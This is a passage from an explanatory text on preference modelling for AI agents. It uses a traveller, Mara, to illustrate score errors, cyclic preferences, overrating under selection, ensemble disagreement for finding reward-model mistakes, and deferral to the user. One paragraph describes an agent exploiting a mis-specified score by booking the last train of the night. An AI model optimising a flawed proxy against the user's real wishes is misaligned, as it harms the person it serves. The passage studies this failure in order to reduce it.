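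This comparison favours the model with scores because it assumes that the scores are correct and that the flexible learner treats each pair as unrelated to the rest. But the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector, shares information between pairs. The formulas are also upper limits on the errors, so they don't show that the flexible learner will do worse by that amount.

If the preferences contain a cycle, the scores have an error that no amount of data can remove. In the cycle among the three hotels, Mara picks the winner of each pair 70% of the time and the best-fitting scores predict 50%, so the error stays at 20 percentage points. By the first formula, a learner that treats the pairs separately has a 95% chance of a smaller error after 60 answers per pair. That requires 180 questions about three hotels, far more than Mara would answer to book a room.

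### How selection exploits both kinds of error

An agent that picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose 16 trains are equally good for Mara, and the agent's estimates of their value have independent random errors with a standard deviation of £10. On average, the agent will overrate the train it picks by about £18. With 1,000 trains, it will overrate its pick by about £32, and doubling the errors doubles both figures. A flexible model fitted to too few answers is prone to this overrating, and generating more options makes it worse.

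Simple models also have errors that an optimiser can exploit. A score that gives a positive weight to the departure hour ranks the noon train above the 9:00. If the agent can search the whole timetable, it will book the last train of the night. Collecting more answers doesn't fix this, because the error comes from the form of the score.

Formenti and colleagues study how to find such mistakes before they do harm. They trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset and measured how much the models disagreed about new comparisons. An AI judge supplied the correct answers, so the test doesn't measure agreement with people. The models' average prediction was right 92% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59% in the tenth where they disagreed most.

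An agent could use disagreement among the five models to decide when to ask a person. In these data, 24.3% of predictions were wrong. If a person correctly answered the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement, the error rate would fall to about 20.2%. That would remove a sixth of the errors, compared with a tenth if the agent asked about comparisons at random. Most errors would remain, partly because all five models can agree on the wrong answer.

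Researchers can also search for mistakes deliberately. Formenti and colleagues trained one language model to write responses on which the five preference models would agree, and another to write alternatives on which they would disagree. The share of generated comparisons that both passed a threshold for disagreement and reversed the judge's preference rose from 4.4% before this training to 9.6% after it. People could label these comparisons to improve the preference models, though the paper includes no test of whether this makes the models more reliable.

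### What a designer can give up

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that every way of representing preferences involves a tension between expressivity, structure and tractability. Structure here means limits on the form of the preferences, which let an agent generalize from a few answers to many cases. A list of all comparisons is highly expressive but has almost no structure. An additive score has a lot of structure and is easy to compute, but it can't represent Mara's preferences about dinner and a room. A CP-net with loops has structure and can represent them, but comparing two outcomes may take too long.

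A designer can make a different trade-off for each attribute. With ten attributes, an additive score with a bonus for each of the 45 pairs needs 55 numbers. If only dinner and a room affect each other, it needs eleven. Such a score still can't express gaps, but the agent can store a range for any weight that Mara leaves open, such as the one for emissions. This adds expressivity only where she has shown that she needs it, but the agent may never ask about another pair of attributes that also matter together.

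Deferral lets an agent use a simpler model, but it takes Mara's time. Suppose the agent thinks her weight for emissions is equally likely to be 40 or 60. Whether it books the £90 flight or the £140 train, it has an even chance of making a £10 mistake, so a correct answer from her is worth £5 on average. If she values the time and trouble of answering at less than that, the agent should ask. If the train costs £100, both weights favour it and the answer is worth nothing. This calculation assumes she has an exact weight. If her preferences have a real gap instead, neither ticket is a mistake, and the reason to ask is that she may want to make the choice herself.

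An agent with a richer model may also have to defer because it runs out of time. If it stops searching for a chain between two packages after a minute, it hasn't determined whether Mara's statements rank them. It should record this pair separately from those she can't rank and those her statements leave open. It can then show her the two packages. She may know at once which she prefers, even though the agent could not work it out from her statements in time.
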